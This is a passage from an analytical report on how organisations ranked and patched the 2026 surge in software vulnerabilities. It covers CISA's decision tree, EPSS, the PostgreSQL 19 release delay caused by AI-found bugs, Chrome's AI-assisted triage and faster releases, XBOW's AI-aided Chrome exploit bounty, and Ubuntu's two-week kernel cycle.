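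- Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists the possible deadlines. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to apply the fix and must also check whether an attacker has already got in. Other combinations give them three days without that check, 14 days, or 60 days, or allow them to leave the flaw unpatched until the next system upgrade.

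ComplianceHub.Wiki says the earlier directive set the same deadline for every KEV flaw, and it gives two examples of how deadlines differ under the new one. An old flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server got a three-day deadline because attackers could take over any copy exposed to the internet. A flaw in libuser, a Linux component, got two weeks because attackers can use it only if they already have access to the machine.

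CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, but each agency must determine which of its own machines face the internet. This is the method's weak point because large organizations often lack a complete list of their machines. The tree also leaves out what a machine is used for. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends also considering business impact, which would separate a payroll server from a test server with the same flaw. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, is extending the approach beyond the agencies by requiring its suppliers to adopt matching rules by December 7.

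**Reachability checks** test whether a program ever runs the flawed code. Most programs include other people's libraries but use only some of the functions in them. A tool traces which functions the program can call. If the flawed one isn't among them, an attacker usually can't exploit it. But the tool can miss calls that the program sets up only while running, for example through plug-ins. The next version may also start using the function. The check is little use to customers who can't see the program's code, such as those running Windows.

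### A worked example

A hypothetical company with four flaws shows how much the choice of ranking method matters. The first flaw is in a library inside a reporting program that only employees can reach. The second, published yesterday, affects the public customer forum. The third is in the gateway employees use to connect from home, and attackers already exploit it elsewhere. The fourth, on the office PCs, gives full control to someone who already has access to the machine, and attackers exploit it too.

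| Flaw | CVSS | In KEV | EPSS | Public | Automatable | Control gained | Flawed code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 9.1 | No | 20% | No | Yes | Partial | No |
| Forum | 8.8 | No | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | Total | Yes |
| Gateway | 8.1 | Yes | 70% | Yes | Yes | Total | Yes |
| Office PCs | 7.8 | Yes | 4% | No | No | Total | Yes |

The methods put them in these orders:

| Method | Order |
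|---|---|
| CVSS | Library, forum, gateway, office PCs |
| KEV | Gateway and office PCs tied, then library and forum tied |
| EPSS | Gateway, library, office PCs, forum |
| CISA's decision tree | Gateway (3 days and a check for intruders), forum (3 days), office PCs (14 days), library (60 days or later) |
| Reachability | Forum, gateway and office PCs tied, then library |

A team that follows CVSS fixes the library first, though nobody can exploit it, and the gateway third. EPSS ranks the gateway first but the forum last, because the model has almost no data on a day-old flaw. The decision tree gives the most sensible order here, because it puts the gateway first and has the team fix the forum before any attack is recorded.

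It does so only because the company knows that its forum faces the internet. If the forum ran on a server that some department set up years ago and forgot, the team might answer that question wrongly or never ask it. The methods work better together. A team could use the tree to set deadlines, EPSS to order the flaws within each deadline, and reachability to postpone flaws like the one in the library.

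### How many flaws are urgent?

By the October release, 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the KEV catalog in 2026, equal to about 0.65% of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed that year. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs on Security that teams would do well to patch those 26 first.

The percentage is rough. CISA sometimes lists flaws years after they are fixed, so some of the 26 may not be among the 4,000. But more than 1,400 of the fixes came out in the October release, which left attackers almost no time to use those flaws. Without the October fixes, the share is about 1%.

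Other counts are similarly low. Recorded Future identified 446 exploited flaws in 2025, when there were nearly 50,000 disclosures. Looking ahead from May to the end of 2026, Gamblin predicted that only 47 of GitHub's 7,773 CVEs and 22 of VulnCheck's 3,027 would be in the KEV catalog or have an EPSS score above 10%. FIRST compares the disclosures to heavy rain and the dangerous flaws to the much smaller amount of water that could flood the house. It told teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load through the end of 2026, and teams that maintain code to prepare for roughly double the work. It also advised organizations to budget by the number of products they run, because that drives their workload more than the number of flaws does, which fits the way Microsoft bundles its fixes.

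If this is right, the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because most of it can wait. But Help Net Security reports both that the urgent share has held steady and that the patching burden stays flat, and these can't both be true when the total doubles. If 1% of flaws are urgent, an increase from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 raises the number of urgent ones a team has to consider from 500 to 1,000.

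The number of exploited flaws has in fact risen, though the lists disagree about how much:

| Count | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| All published CVEs, according to Talos | Up 105% |
| Additions to the KEV catalog, according to Talos | Up 37% |
| Additions to the KEV catalog, according to KBY Technologies | Up 45% |
| Exploited flaws counted by Google, as a monthly average | Up about 67% |
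| Exploited flaws as a share of all CVEs, according to VulnCheck | Steady at about 1.4% |

The Google figure comes from 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's steady share implies that its count roughly doubled along with the total. Estimates of the growth in urgent work therefore range from a third to a doubling. That is a real burden for a team that was already behind, although by most of these counts it is much less than the growth in CVEs.

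### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

These lists record attacks only after they happen, which is a stronger objection to relying on them. A flaw enters the KEV catalog only after a victim notices and reports an attack. The delay mattered less when attackers took months to develop an attack, but AI may be shortening that time.

Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare patched and unpatched versions of programs. They attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to fast attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. As an example, they cite a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw became public in February. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more groups were using it within a week.

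Several organizations have measured the time to attack, but each starts the clock at a different point.

| Who measured it | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | The CVE is published | First known attack | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | Someone publishes a demonstration of the attack | Attacks begin | Within 48 hours in 88% of cases |
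| Microsoft | Discovery "in the wild" | A working attack exists | Median well under 24 hours |

These results are compatible. If attackers ignore a flaw for three months, then start using it within two days of someone publishing a demonstration, VulnCheck would count about 90 days and CrowdStrike under 48 hours. All three figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked.

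VulnCheck's median is the most useful of the three for setting deadlines, because every team can see when a CVE comes out. The drop from 120 to 80 days suggests that attackers have become faster, but there are two other possible explanations. If the 2026 figure covers only flaws published in 2026, it leaves out slow cases, such as a flaw published in May that isn't attacked until December. If it covers attacks on flaws of any age, the surge in new CVEs would lower the median by itself, because more of the flaws available to attackers are recent. Cornelißen doesn't say which method VulnCheck used. Attackers probably are getting faster, given what Google has seen, but the drop isn't a reliable measure of how much.

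The 120-day median also doesn't show how much the time to first attack varies. According to Recorded Future, VulnCheck found that attackers had used nearly 29% of 2025's exploited flaws on or before the day the CVE was published. If the median covers the same flaws, about 21% were first attacked between publication and day 120, and the other half later. A company that patches everything within 60 days would already have fixed that later half before any attack. Patching within three days would help with some of the 21%, and those cases may be becoming more common.

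For the 29%, ranking CVEs comes too late to prevent the first attacks. Taking a machine off the public internet, or limiting what an intruder can reach from it, can help before anyone has published the flaw.

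## PostgreSQL 19: a release delayed by bug reports

Ranking helps a team decide which flaws can wait. In 2026 the developers of PostgreSQL could also remove buggy new code before anyone depended on it.

PostgreSQL is an open-source database whose oldest code dates back about 40 years. Companies such as EDB and Databricks employ several of its leading developers, but no company owns it. A limited group of developers, called committers, decides what goes into the official code.

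The PostgreSQL project publishes one major version a year. After the feature freeze on April 8, developers add no new features to that year's version and spend the summer testing and fixing it. They publish several beta versions for testing, then a release candidate, which should be almost identical to the final version. Robert Haas, a PostgreSQL committer who works at Databricks, writes in *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (2026) that over the past decade the final version has always appeared between mid-September and mid-October. In 2025, for example, the release candidate for version 18 was due on September 4 and the final version on September 25 (Lane, 2025, *Schedule for PG 18 RC and GA releases*).

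On September 3, 2026, Katz told developers in *PostgreSQL 19 Beta 4 release date* (2026) that the fourth beta would be late because of an "influx of issues", and that the project still hoped to release version 19 by the end of October. The release candidate came out on October 15, six weeks later in the year than the 2025 candidate. By then the project also had a large batch of fixes for older versions due on November 12. It decided to include these in version 19 before releasing it, according to the PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 19 RC 1 Released!* (2026).

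The final version came out on November 19, about five weeks after the usual window ended. If the project had released it three weeks after the release candidate, as in 2025, it would have come out around November 5. Waiting for the November fixes therefore added about two weeks to the delay, and the long beta caused the rest.

The main new feature in PostgreSQL 19 is REPACK (CONCURRENTLY), which reorganizes a table while it stays in use. The PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *PostgreSQL 19 Released!* (2026) also lists more control over how the database carries out queries, and faster automatic cleanup. Eisentraut (2026), in *The reverts will continue until morale improves*, counts 8 to 10 significant features that developers withdrew from the release after the beta period began, and says one would be normal. Developers withdrew three large features between August 27 and September 15,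 very late in the release cycle.

### What Haas counted

Haas compared the number of commits, or recorded changes to the code, from April 8 to September 25 in 2025 and 2026. The project keeps separate copies of the code, called branches, for different versions. Work on future versions goes into the master branch. The coming release gets its own branch during the summer, and the previous release already has one. A fix that all three branches need counts as one commit in each.

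| Commits, April 8 to September 25 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master branch | 1,037 | 1,443 | Up 39% |
| Coming release (18, then 19) | 724 | 1,169 | Up 61% |
| Previous release (17, then 18) | 248 | 433 | Up 75% |
| Master only (first row minus second) | 313 | 274 | Down 12% |
| Coming release but not the previous one (second row minus third) | 476 | 736 | Up 55% |

The second row is the best measure of repair work on the new version. Developers can't add features after the freeze, so these commits are mostly fixes, with some tests, documentation and withdrawals. The third row covers changes to software that people already use. The fourth is a rough measure of work on the following year's version, which for 2026 is version 20.

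The last row, which Haas does not give, helps to separate bugs in new code from bugs in old code. It assumes that nearly every fix to the previous release also went into the coming one. Commits to the coming release rose by 445. Of these, 185 also went into the previous release, so they mostly corrected older code, and the other 260 went only into the new version. New features therefore account for a little over half of the increase, and bugs in already released code account for most of the rest.

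Haas's explanation is that a huge number of people now use language models to find and report bugs in PostgreSQL. Haas says nobody on the project really believes the main cause is that committers made more mistakes in 2026. The increase in fixes to the previous release supports that view, because mistakes made in 2026 can't explain bugs in code that shipped in 2025.

According to Haas, this affected the schedule in two ways. First, there were more bugs to fix. Models can draft fixes, but a committer still has to review each one because the drafts are sometimes wrong or don't meet the project's standards. Second, committers had less time than usual to review the new features because they were working on security problems and other bugs in older versions, so they took longer to work out which features weren't ready.

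The figures fit this account but don't prove it. A commit doesn't show how someone found the bug, and Haas gives no count of reports, with or without AI. The comparison also covers only two years. If version 18 was unusually buggy, that alone would raise the number of fixes to the previous release. Counts for versions 14 to 16 would help rule this out.

The fall from 313 to 274 commits is weaker evidence that bug reports displaced other work. The drop is small, and part of it could come from when the project created the new branch, since separate work on the next version starts only then. Committers made 406 more commits to master than the year before. If Haas is right, they mainly lost time for review, and reviewing a feature without changing it produces no commit.

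Haas's article first appeared on October 21 with the subtitle "LLMs are finding bugs faster than committers can fix them". The commit counts can't establish that, because they include only finished fixes. On their own, they show that committers fixed bugs much faster than before. The project still withdrew features and missed its usual release date despite the extra fixes, which is better evidence that committers couldn't keep up.

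### Eisentraut's explanations

The first explanation Peter Eisentraut offers is that the code may not have been good enough, although he wrote or committed some of the withdrawn features and so has reason not to blame it. His second is that developers, after several good years, may have happened to attempt too many hard features at once. He expects that several causes combined, in different proportions for each feature.

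Some features had serious design faults that nobody could have corrected quickly. Others had many fairly harmless bugs that appear only in unusual circumstances. Eisentraut says that in earlier years users would have run into these bugs gradually, and developers would have fixed them over the five years after release. With AI-assisted review, a developer can get about forty reports at once. Each may need only a three-line change, but somebody still has to reproduce the bug, check the change, test it and commit it. At an illustrative three hours per report, forty reports would take 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time.

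Developers wrote most of the affected code before AI review became this good, so the standard rose after they had finished. Eisentraut says that, for the same reason, careless use of AI to write code, or "vibe coding", was mostly not to blame. Daniel Gustafsson, another committer, made a similar point in August, when a colleague said AI had failed to make the new features more stable.

Eisentraut also says that many senior developers were busy with vulnerabilities from April to August. As a result, the usual review of new features shrank during the first part of the beta period and picked up again in August, when little time was left.

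The project's public list of problems to resolve before release, *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items* on the PostgreSQL wiki, fits this timing. Developers resolved 14 of its entries in the four weeks between the second and third betas, and more than 70 in the six weeks between the third and fourth. The increase may overstate the change in bug reports. In late August, Nathan Bossart, a developer, said the release management team could now use language models to find email discussions that belonged on the list, and had just sent out a "barrage" of messages about them.

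His last main explanation is the complexity of PostgreSQL. Users expect every feature to work with every other feature. A new kind of query may have to work on a table split into parts, inside a saved query, with restrictions on who may see each row. Nobody can test all the combinations by hand, but automated testing with AI quickly finds ones that fail.

The evidence counts against coincidence as the main explanation for the whole year, because an unlucky choice of new features wouldn't increase fixes to the previous release. It is much less useful for judging whether the new features were unusually weak, since normal features under much closer inspection would also produce a long list of fixes. Running the same models on features from version 17 or 18, as they stood at their own freeze, and comparing the number of bugs could help separate the two explanations. Bruce Momjian, a longtime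 developer, asked in August whether the new features had needed unusually many fixes compared with earlier ones. Several colleagues thought so and suspected AI, but they were giving impressions.

Haas and Eisentraut differ on how long the problem will last. Eisentraut expects it to resolve itself for new features, unless AI review keeps improving at its current rate, because developers can now run the same checks before they commit code. Haas worries about forty years of old bugs and isn't sure how the project will catch up. Both could be right, since better checks on new code would have prevented many of the 260 extra commits that concerned only version 19, but none of the 185 that also went into version 18.

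### Repairing or withdrawing a feature

On August 25, Haas (2026), in *scary patch contest*, asked other developers whether to withdraw any of six heavily corrected features. He had used Claude to pick the "scariest" features based on the bugs developers had fixed since the freeze.

| Feature | Fixes by August 25 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| REPACK, including the CONCURRENTLY option | 28 | Kept |
| Turning checks for data corruption on or off while the database runs | About 25 | Withdrawn |
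| Changing a record for only part of the period it covers (FOR PORTION OF) | 17 | Withdrawn |
| Property graph queries | 17 | Withdrawn |
| Faster checks that linked records exist | About 16 | Kept |
| Importing statistics from another database | 7 | Kept |

The number of fixes didn't decide which feature the project withdrew. It withdrew property graph queries, which had fewer fixes than REPACK and bugs that Claude rated as less severe.

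SQL property graph queries would have let people search ordinary tables as a network. A bank could treat accounts as points and payments as lines between them, then look for money that passes through three accounts and returns to the first. The PostgreSQL Commitfest's *SQL Property Graph Queries (SQL/PGQ)* (2024) lists the proposal as under review from March 2024 until a committer accepted it in March 2026, so the feature was not rushed. The first beta announcement, in June, presented it as a new feature.

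Tom Lane, another longtime developer, was "quite afraid" of it because some of the fixes under discussion would change the system catalogs, the internal tables in which PostgreSQL records what a database contains. The project avoids changing their structure within a major version, so that users can install updates without converting their databases. Lane was willing to bet dinner that someone would find a bug after release that required such a change, in which case users would have to wait for version 20 to get the fix.

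On September 2, Plageman (2026) described the release management team's concerns in *Re: PGQ catalog representation and pg_dump support*. Deleting a table that belonged to a graph could leave behind records of the graph's labels, which could block later changes to the graph or make it impossible to back up and restore. A developer had posted a stopgap patch the day before, but the proper solution was too large for version 19.

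Another bug could break a saved query after someone removed a property from one part of a graph, even though the property still existed elsewhere. Nobody had posted a fix, and in some cases developers hadn't agreed on the correct behavior because they were still working out what the SQL standard required. More programmers or more AI-written patches wouldn't have helped much to settle those questions. Plageman wrote that withdrawal would remove the time pressure and let developers solve the problems properly in version 20.

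Eisentraut agreed the next day: "Ok, let's do it." Haas thought the feature needed enough rework that it should be removed from the master branch too. The September 7 removal took out 47 commits, according to Command Prompt's *Two features just left PostgreSQL 19*.

REPACK (CONCURRENTLY) had worse bugs, including some that lost data, but there was more agreement about its design. When people change or delete many rows, a table accumulates unused space. The older commands for removing it block access to the table until they finish. The new command copies the table while applications keep using the original, and blocks access only while it swaps the two. The original commit message, which *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19* reproduces, listed some "loose ends", including that only one such operation could run at a time on the whole system. Developers later added code to lift this limit, but withdrew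 the code after finding it fundamentally flawed.

Haas argued that the project might never have accepted the feature with that limit. This was a reasonable but not conclusive case for withdrawing it. The colleagues who replied mostly disagreed. Andrew Dunstan thought the feature was still worth having because the alternatives were poor. Amit Kapila voted to keep it because other developers had reviewed the code and agreed on the design. The remaining limits were inconvenient, but the project could lift them in a later version.

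Keeping REPACK (CONCURRENTLY) was risky. Between the fourth beta and the October candidate, developers fixed two more bugs that could make it lose data. The fixes partly support Haas's fear that the feature had many undiscovered bugs, and they show that another few weeks of testing were useful.

Press coverage has since cited the figure of 28 fixes as a measure of how troubled the feature was, but it is only a rough one. Claude compiled the figure, and one developer warned in the replies that different models give very different results when they review code. Antonin Houska, who wrote most of REPACK, said one of the two security-related fixes probably corrected an older problem.

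Withdrawing a feature can clear a backlog with very little work. The wiki lists five bugs in FOR PORTION OF that developers resolved with a single commit removing the feature. But this works only before release. After that, removing a feature would break the programs people have built around it, so the project has to support it for years. Other volunteer projects have limited the work in different ways, such as curl's pause on security reports.

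Removing the features means that users wait at least another year for them and developers lose work they had nearly finished. Drake (2026), in *Re: scary patch contest*, proposed moving the whole release to spring 2027 so that the features could mature. He runs Command Prompt, a PostgreSQL support company, and said no customer had told him they needed version 19. The project removed the features instead. In *PostgreSQL 19 Beta 4 Released!* (PostgreSQL Global Development Group, 2026), it said that it put reliability first and also valued a predictable schedule.

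The project then missed the schedule anyway. Eisentraut thought two more months could have been enough to deal with the smaller bugs, if developers had been free to concentrate on them. The release came out about two months after the last of the three large withdrawals. In hindsight, the project might have been able to save a feature such as FOR PORTION OF, though the developers didn't know in September how long the delay would be and were still busy with security fixes.

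### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Most of the bugs that delayed PostgreSQL 19 were not vulnerabilities. Claude described five of the about 110 fixes in its list as related to security, including the one that Houska disputed. Those labels are informal, and a few of the other fixes also involved access permissions, but the great majority concerned crashes, wrong results, lost data and similar faults. Few people would have used PostgreSQL 19 for real work before its release, so attackers had little to gain from the bugs.

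A team has more freedom in handling a backlog of ordinary bugs than a backlog of vulnerabilities. In the August discussion, Haas said he didn't especially care about unlikely bugs that real users would rarely run into. That is sensible for a fault that occurs only when someone combines five unusual settings, but not for a vulnerability, because an attacker can create the unusual conditions on purpose. Developers can also discuss an ordinary bug in public and leave it for next year, but they have to keep a vulnerability secret until the fix is ready for every affected version that is still supported.

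The delay is good evidence that AI-assisted searching can produce more bug reports than an experienced team can handle on its normal schedule. It is weaker evidence that vulnerabilities are going unfixed. If Eisentraut is right, the new features suffered partly because senior developers put security first, so PostgreSQL may have kept up with its vulnerabilities while version 19 fell behind. The delay also did little harm to security, since users could stay on version 18 and receive fixes there.

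The regular updates to older versions are more informative about security. The May figures below come from a summary on daily.dev, and the August and November figures come from the PostgreSQL Global Development Group's announcements of versions 18.6 (2026) and 18.7 (2026), respectively.

| 2026 update | Vulnerabilities fixed | Other bugs fixed | Vulnerabilities as a share of all fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
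| May | 11 | Over 60 | About 15% |
| August | 28 | Over 110 | About 20% |
| November | 52 | Over 140 | About 27% |

Ordinary bugs were the majority every time, but vulnerabilities grew almost fivefold in six months, while other bugs slightly more than doubled. *PostgreSQL 19 延期发布背后的开源协作新常态* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, reports 44 security issues from January to September, more than in 2022 to 2025 combined. The November update alone exceeded that total.

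One vulnerability may need a separate correction in each supported version, so the work involved can exceed the number of vulnerabilities. In November the project was supporting five released versions, so 52 vulnerabilities could have required up to 260 corrections, although many probably didn't affect every version. A correction can also cause a regression, which means that something that used to work stops working. In August the project skipped version 18.5 and went straight to 18.6 because it had found a regression.

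Like Microsoft's October release, the updates show that discovery and repair have both sped up, but not how many vulnerabilities remain unfixed. The public list of open items doesn't show that either, because developers keep unfixed vulnerabilities off it.

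## Chrome and Ubuntu: issuing fixes more often

While PostgreSQL's developers took longer over their release, Google and Canonical responded to the surge by releasing fixes more often. Google makes the Chrome browser, and Canonical makes Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system.

Google's Chrome security team reports in *Stronger with every update* (July 30, 2026) that versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, up from fewer than 47, a more than elevenfold increase that is about the same as Microsoft's.

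Reports from outsiders grew as well. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports in 2026 than in all of 2025. If that covers three full months, reports were arriving at more than four times the average rate in 2025.

Google also searches Chrome's code for flaws. Early in 2026 the team built a system for this around Google's Gemini models, and later added other companies' models. The system has access to Chrome's past CVEs and its full history of code changes. A separate "critic" model checks the findings against developers' notes on which parts of the browser should trust which. The team runs the search over the same code several times, because a model may find different bugs on each run. The system found one flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years.

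### Sorting reports and writing fixes

Triage of a single Chrome report used to take a person anywhere from 5 minutes to more than 30. Software now does most of this work in four steps:

1. It discards spam, duplicates and reports that don't describe a security flaw in Chrome.
2. It runs the finder's demonstration on the affected versions and records what happens.
3. It adds a severity rating and the date the bug entered the code. Developers can change the rating.
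4. It sends the report to the developer responsible for that part of the browser.

Google estimates that this saves hundreds of hours of developer time a month, though it says the figure is hard to measure. The estimate is plausible, since 300 hours would cover 1,200 reports at 15 minutes each. The main risk of sorting reports this way is that the filter rejects real flaws by mistake, and Google gives no figure for how many it rejects.

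AI models also propose fixes for most of the vulnerabilities. One agent writes several candidate fixes, and a critic agent picks the best. The two then go back and forth, as a programmer and a reviewer would, until the fix works and matches the style of the surrounding code. Other agents write tests that run on every system Chrome supports, which Google says can save weeks of work. A human developer then reviews the result.

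Some AI tools check new code before it ships. Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent for repairing security flaws, examine the latest changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May, these checks kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser, including at least one critical flaw. Catching a flaw at this stage takes much less effort than fixing it later, because no user has to install an update.

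The 1,072 fixes are good evidence that Google can repair flaws much faster than it used to. They are weaker evidence about AI-written patches, because the total includes every finished fix, whoever wrote it. Google doesn't say how many AI-written patches its developers accepted, rewrote or rejected, or how many caused problems later. OpenAI's 0.53% removal rate is more informative about later problems, but it comes from a different system and doesn't count patches that stayed in place without fully fixing the flaw.

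Even a high acceptance rate at Google wouldn't show that other projects would accept such patches. Chrome's reviewers work for the company that built the tools and can change the tools when the patches are bad, but a volunteer who receives a patch from a stranger's AI agent can't.

### The wait for a release and a restart

Most of Chrome's code is open source, so attackers can read a fix as soon as a developer adds it to the public code, without working backward from a patch as they must with Windows. An ordinary change then takes weeks to reach most users. Google calls this delay the patch gap.

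To shorten the gap, developers copy fixes for the more severe flaws into the version people are using and watch it for new crashes. Google is also moving from releasing a major version of Chrome every four weeks to every two weeks, with weekly security updates. In July it was testing two security releases a week.

Chrome downloads updates in the background, but a fix protects the user only after the browser restarts. Google says triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days, so the wait for a restart can be a large part of the time a user is exposed.

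A simple calculation shows how much each delay matters. Suppose Google releases an update every T days and a user restarts Chrome every R days, both at regular intervals. If a fix is equally likely to be ready at any point between releases, the average wait from finished fix to protected user is

(T + R) / 2.

| Days between releases | Days between restarts | Average wait in days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 8.5 |
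| 3.5 | 10 | 6.75 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 2.75 |

If releases came twice as often, someone who restarts every ten days would wait only a fifth less time for a fix. Restarting every two days instead would cut the wait nearly in half without any extra releases.

Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac has restarted itself when an update is waiting and the user has closed every window. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace parts of the browser one at a time while it runs, so that most updates wouldn't need a full restart. Companies can already set Chrome to remind employees to restart it and eventually force a restart.

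### Google's study of exploited and AI-found flaws

Faster releases protect people if attackers mostly use flaws that already have a patch. They help less if attackers mostly use zero-days, because the first victims are attacked before Google has a patch to release.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers exploited flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. It separates zero-days from n-days, which are flaws that were already public when attackers used them. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages for zero-days and for all exploited flaws, and the difference between them is the monthly average for n-days.

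| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |
| All | 10.5 | 18 |

Exploitation of n-days nearly tripled and accounted for 60% of the increase, which supports Google's case for issuing fixes faster. Still, zero-days were the majority in both periods, and their number jumped to 22 in August. One month may not indicate a trend, but if zero-days stay at that level, faster patching will help less than the averages suggest.

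In the same study, half of the flaws that AI probably found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of all the others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance.

| Google's own risk rating, 2026 | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

The AI-found flaws are more serious on average because far fewer of them are low-risk. The share in the top categories is the same.

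Google itself thinks the difference arises largely because researchers tend to point AI agents at important systems, so it doesn't show that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws. AI-found flaws are also hard to identify because most CVE records don't name the tool used. Cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, as Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Researchers may also be more likely to mention AI when a flaw is impressive, which would raise the share of serious flaws among those credited to AI.

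Neither Mascellino nor Markovic gives the number of AI-found flaws in the sample. Even 100 flaws would be enough to distinguish 50% from 26%, so chance is a smaller worry than how Google learned about these flaws.

VulnCheck reported that AI-found flaws were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives the share exploited as about 1%. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a program may still go unexploited because hardly anyone uses the program or because its users patched it in time. Google calls the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

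### XBOW's $250,000 Chrome attack

In October, the security company XBOW announced that Google had paid it $250,000 for a working attack on Chrome. The attack combined three previously unknown flaws and could run code on a Windows computer when its user just opened a web page. About a billion people were exposed before the fix, according to XBOW's press release, *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). XBOW says nobody used the flaws to attack anyone.

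One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the attack in six days, from August 2 to 7, by directing AI agents that ran OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts, while people chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which flaws to combine. The model charges came to about $40,000, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026).

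Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. At an invented rate of $15,000 per person-month, that work would have cost $360,000 to $540,000, more than Google's largest reward. If the costs are $40,000 plus a week's pay, the same reward leaves a profit of around $200,000.

The comparison makes the six-day run look more impressive than it was, though. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full attack on Chrome took two months. The six-day attack drew on what the company had learned. XBOW also sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in reporting a striking number. Someone starting from nothing would probably need much longer than six days, but an attacker who has already done the preparation could expect to save a similar amount of time on the next attack.

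The attack nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws it used, but XBOW had prepared spares and swapped in another. This is limited evidence that separate AI searches find the same flaws, which makes long embargoes risky. Google had also apparently found the flaw but not yet delivered the fix, since the flaw presumably still worked in the version XBOW was attacking.

Google fixed one of the three flaws in an update on August 25 and another on September 3, 18 and 27 days after the six-day run ended. The fix for the remaining flaw came out in the same version of Chrome. If XBOW reported the flaws promptly, these fixes took far longer than the one to two days given in Google's July post, though that figure may cover only the most urgent cases. *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the September 3 update also fixed Chrome's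 sixth exploited zero-day of the year.

After the jump in reports early in the year, Google changed its reward program to favor flaws that its own search was missing. It had also cut some rewards, but in October it quadrupled the base rates for flaws in how Chrome handles memory, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026). Lower rewards make sense for flaws that Google can find cheaply by itself. The partial reversal may mean that it still needs outsiders to find the difficult ones.

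### Ubuntu's two-week cycle

In September 2026, Canonical announced a single two-week cycle for releasing fixes to Ubuntu's kernel. The kernel is the core of Linux. It controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The main Linux project publishes fixes, and Canonical copies them into the kernels of every Ubuntu version it supports.

Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) describes the previous schedule, which had regular four-week cycles and overlapping two-week cycles for critical and high-severity flaws. Because the worst flaws already had a two-week schedule, the new cycle seems to help mainly with less severe flaws and ordinary bugs. For these, the average wait between a finished fix and the next release falls from two weeks to one.

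Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes Canonical giving two reasons. The first is that AI has turned the search for bugs into "a highly automated engine". The second is that the kernel project now assigns its own CVE numbers, and has given them to thousands of bugs on the grounds that almost any kernel bug could be a vulnerability. The project began doing this in 2024, before the surge in AI-found flaws. Some of the growth in kernel CVEs therefore comes from how the project labels bugs, though Canonical's staff and customers still have to deal with the entries.

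Two weeks is still a long time if attackers can build an exploit within hours. So Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, or to say clearly that there isn't one and suggest general precautions. It did something similar in May for a flaw called Copy Fail, which let someone with limited access to a machine take control of it. Canonical's security team issued an update that switched off the affected part of the kernel, and the kernel team started its next security cycle early. With a workaround like this, anyone who relies on the disabled part must do without it until the patch arrives.

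The shorter cycle leaves less time for testing. Canonical says in Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)* that kernel updates should be reliable and unlikely to break anything. Ubuntu's *Stable Kernel Release Cadence*, an older planning document, aimed to get fixes to users sooner, but also to confirm that each fix works and run a full set of tests on every kernel before release. These checks limit how quickly Canonical can release fixes.

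Canonical has struggled with a short cycle before. It explained in its *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement* that urgent flaws, customer requests and regressions often disrupted its three-week cycle. It then had to extend the cycle, which delayed some security fixes. It moved to the four-week schedule, with security releases in between, to be faster and more predictable. The new cycle is shorter than the old three-week one, and urgent flaws are now more common.

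If the full tests took five working days, they would use a quarter of a four-week cycle but half of a two-week one. If they revealed a regression on the eighth working day of a two-week cycle, the team would have two days to correct it or remove the change before missing the release date. More automated tests could make up for the shorter cycle, and a single schedule should be easier to run than two overlapping ones. The best early sign of trouble would be how often Canonical has to postpone a release or withdraw a kernel.

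### Backport gaps

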